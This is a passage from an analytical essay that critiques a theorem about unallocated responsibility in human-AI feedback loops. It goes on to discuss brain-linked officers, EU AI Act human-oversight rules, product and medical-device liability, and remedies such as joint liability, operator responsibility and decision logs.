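4. Completeness requires 100%, so 16% of the responsibility has nowhere to go.

More audits or oversight boards would not help, according to Tibebu and Shemtaga, unless they reduced the agents' autonomy. The theorem doesn't apply if information flows only one way, with people reviewing AI output and the AI not adapting to their reactions, however autonomous the agents are. Tibebu and Shemtaga work through three invented cases. A hospital system scores 0.175, far below its threshold of 0.67. A group of traders and trading agents scores 0.621, just below the same threshold. A system that drafts policy for elected officials has no mixed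 loop.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 synthetic collectives, each with five people and five AI agents, at three densities of connection. Every collective above its threshold had some unallocated responsibility, and none below it did. This result was almost guaranteed, because the unallocated share is calculated from the same quantities as the threshold. They describe the test as a check of internal consistency, not as evidence about real systems.

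The details of the test are puzzling too. The test drew each agent's two kinds of autonomy at random between 0 and 1. In a densely connected collective, the smallest mixed loop almost always has two members, so all five agents would need a compound autonomy above 0.5 to put the collective above the threshold. That should happen about once in 12,000 collectives. Yet the paper reports an average unallocated share for collectives above the threshold at every density, reaching 28% at the highest density.

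### Where the theorem breaks down

The weakest step is the limit on what members can foresee. The proof limits how much a member's knowledge reduces their uncertainty about the outcome, then treats this as a limit on the probability they can give it, which is a different quantity. If 95% of the loop's matches are false, an officer who knows that figure can predict with 95% confidence that the next match will be false, even if she knows nothing about how the network works. Yet the proof would cap her foresight at 28%. One formula in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's base rate, but the final limit leaves it out.

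The foreseeability requirement is also much stricter than ordinary law. A driver who runs a red light may have only a 1% chance of hitting somebody. Under this requirement, he could bear at most 1% of the responsibility for a collision. Courts ask whether that kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether it was likely. The example involves no AI and no loop, yet most of the responsibility is still left unassigned, so the conflict between foreseeability and completeness has little to do with autonomous agents.

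It also undermines the claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold. To prove this claim, Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 100%. They base this assumption on the NESS test, but that is a test of causation, and several people can cause an accident without any of them foreseeing it.

Excluding everyone outside the loop is also questionable. The security company may not take part in individual decisions, but it chose the network's initial settings, and different settings could have produced a different match. According to the appendix, an outsider's action leaves the equations that govern the members unchanged. That may be true, but changing an equation's input can change its result. The company, the decoder's builder and the network's developer, whom the detained man would be most likely to sue, would all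 have a share of zero only if nobody outside the loop could affect it.

It is fair to require that responsibility for compensation add up to 100%, since the man's loss is €20,000 whoever caused it, but blame doesn't have to. If everyone took reasonable care, there may be no blame to divide, and insisting on 100% would mean blaming somebody who did nothing wrong. When people are at fault, blame can add up to more than 100%, because two robbers who plan a crime together can each be fully to blame for it.

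Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker requirement, that the shares add up to some lower total. Requiring only 80% would raise the threshold for a loop of three from 0.67 to 0.73. They also acknowledge that allowing coalitions to share responsibility might restore full allocation, and that the impossibility disappears if it's enough for the collective as a whole to have caused the outcome. So the theorem doesn't rule out shared liability, because it assumes that every share belongs to one individual member.

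Paying attention to feedback loops is still useful because when an AI agent and its reviewer adapt to each other, investigators will struggle to separate their contributions. An operator can avoid some of this difficulty by preventing agents from adjusting to a reviewer's response until the decision is made.

### Would a brain link make an agent more accountable?

In this model, a BMI could lower an agent's epistemic autonomy by tying its beliefs to a person's. This is an inference from the definition, and no study has tested it. Suppose the agent in the earlier example receives decoded readings of its supervisor's confidence and takes them into account. If this reduced its epistemic autonomy from 0.8 to 0.7, its compound autonomy would fall from 0.72 to 0.63. If both agents were linked in this way, the loop of three would drop below its threshold of 0.67, and the shares could total as much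 as 111%.

The change would require little data. If the agent's beliefs contained ten bits of uncertainty, one more bit of shared information would be enough, and about two yes-or-no readings at 90% accuracy would provide it.

But shared information is symmetrical, so the figure is the same whether the agent follows the officer, the officer follows the agent, or both react to the same picture. Automation bias, or a write channel that fed the agent's conclusions into her brain, would lower the agent's epistemic autonomy score just as a read channel would. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe a score of zero as meaning that human input fully determines the agent's beliefs, but an agent that completely controlled its supervisor's beliefs would also score zero.

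To test whether the officer had real control, the company would have to change only her judgement. It could give her information that the agent doesn't have, such as the suspect's real height, and see whether the agent changed its answer and whether she could stop it from acting. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) separates epistemic responsibility gaps from "control misalignments", and a brain link might reduce the first without affecting the second. People could trace what the officer and the agent each believed, but she might still have been unable to prevent the detention.

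### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system. Meeting these requirements on paper doesn't guarantee that oversight works, for the reasons discussed earlier. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the system's instructions for use.

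Article 14 has a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can set this rule aside for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A private company looking for a suspect on its own behalf could not rely on that exception.

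The company would have only a weak argument that the three officers who voted "match" at the airport gave more than enough confirmations. The Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, does allow one of the two people to be the system's own user. But the officers' votes helped to produce the identification, and no officer then checked it. A decoder's estimate that an officer felt sure is not a confirmation either, because she might feel sure and still want to look at his passport.

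Officers who could see each other's answers, or feel them through brain stimulation, would have an even weaker claim to have confirmed the match separately. If two checkers each wrongly confirm 20% of false matches, both would confirm 4% of them if their errors were independent, but could confirm up to 20% if they responded to the same misleading signal. No court appears to have ruled on what "separately" means for people with linked brains. It would be sensible to use two people outside the link who can't see each other's answers.

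None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, and the National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI embedded in regulated products, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry. Article 14 would not have protected a man whom the company detained in 2026. Once it applies, it will set duties for developers and users of AI but will not itself award compensation.

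The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 lets people harmed by a defective product, whether hardware or software, claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. A lost contract and nine hours in a locked room don't qualify by themselves, so the man would probably have to sue the company under national law for negligence or unlawful detention. A wrong answer also doesn't prove a defect, because a network that performs exactly as its maker promised will still misidentify some faces.

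How medical-device law applies depends on the kind of link. The EU's rules generally cover devices with a medical purpose, so they would not cover an EEG cap that estimates an officer's confidence. But they also cover some equipment with no medical purpose, including devices that stimulate the brain through the skull. Adding brain stimulation to the officers' caps could therefore bring that part of the system under much stricter rules.

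A speech implant is a medical device. If an officer with ALS tried to say "that's not him" and the decoder dropped the "not", the implant's maker might be liable for any injury that followed. EU rules require makers of medical devices to have enough financial cover for such claims. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker. An injured person may then have to claim against the operator instead.

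### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Would it compensate the man? | Would it find the cause? | Would it discourage a repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | Yes, if any responsible party can pay | No | Partly, though a careful party may pay for a careless one |
| A legally responsible operator | Yes, if the operator has money or insurance | Not by itself | Yes, because the operator controls the process |
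| The collective as a legal person | Only if it has assets | No | Only if the people behind it also lose something |
| Logs of each member's contribution | No, but they would help him prove his case | Often | Indirectly |
| Checks between institutions | Not usually | Often | Yes, if the checker can stop the system |

Under joint and several liability, a court can make anyone responsible for an indivisible harm pay for all of it, and the responsible parties then divide the bill among themselves. Suppose a court finds the security company 50% responsible, the network's developer 30% and the decoder's builder 20%, but the builder is bankrupt. If each paid only its own share, the man would lose €4,000. Under joint and several liability, he gets the full €20,000 and the other two cover the builder's share. This suits mixed groups because he doesn't have to work out how their members influenced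 one another. The officers would rarely pay, since employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence at work.

The danger is that too many agents are held responsible, which *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) calls a "responsibility glut". That paper considers dividing a group's influence using Shapley values, which average how much difference each member makes across all possible combinations of members. The four match voters have 16 combinations, and each voter gets exactly a quarter of the influence. The network's larger weight made no difference, because any three of the four votes were enough. A group of 30 would have more than a billion combinations. An equal causal share would also be a poor measure of fault if one of the four voters had been asleep.

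Making one operator legally responsible is simpler. The man knows whom to sue, and the operator has a reason to test the system and buy insurance. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns against looking for a human scapegoat when no causal connection links a decision to any particular person. That is a good objection to blaming whichever officer was on duty, but a less persuasive one to blaming a company that chose the system and profits from it.

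The same paper suggests tracing failures by fixing detailed promises about what each agent will do. The decoder's builder could promise that decisions with a reading of 0.7 will be right between 65% and 75% of the time. The network's developer could promise a maximum rate of false matches, and the company could promise that somebody will check documents before anyone is detained. Whoever broke a promise would be the first to answer for the harm. This works only if the promises stay fixed while the software changes, so every update would need a new test.

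Another option is to make the collective itself a legal person. Evans and colleagues point out that a corporation or state already has a single legal standing and acts in ways that no individual member fully controls. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) treats company law, which can assign liability to the firm instead of its employees, as a model for groups of AI agents. A legal person doesn't have to be conscious or have goals, so this option doesn't depend on whether the group is a real agent. The legal person could also outlast the collective's members, which would help someone who discovered a harm years later.

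Making the group a legal person would add very little at the airport, because the security company already is one. It could even make things worse, because the company could register the group separately, leave it with only €100 and make the man claim his money from it. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring assets or insurance before the group starts work and by keeping the company liable for anything the group cannot pay.

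Logs would support all of these remedies. They should record each member's vote, confidence and weight, what each member had seen beforehand, and the software version in use. The AI Act already requires the logs of remote biometric identification systems to identify the people who verified a match. For a linked group, deleting the raw EEG as soon as the decoder has used it protects the officers' privacy, but investigators could then never check whether the decoder had misread it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the raw signal for a few months, only for decisions that led to a detention or something equally serious, and to give access only to an independent investigator.

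Someone outside the company also has to read the logs. Evans and colleagues want institutions to check one another, partly by using AI systems with different values built in. In their example, a labour department's AI audits a company's hiring algorithm for unequal effects on different groups. An aviation regulator could do the same at the airport by sending volunteers through the terminal and counting false matches. But if the regulator used the same network as the company, it would probably miss the same mistakes.

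All of this assumes that somebody runs the collective. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an AI that has no identifiable owner, trades shares and controls its own bank accounts. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) argues that existing frameworks suit systems with a central operator better than open networks of agents. A brain-linked group is easier to regulate in one respect, because people need a physical device that somebody made and sold to join it. Lawmakers could require these devices to connect only to groups with a named and insured operator.
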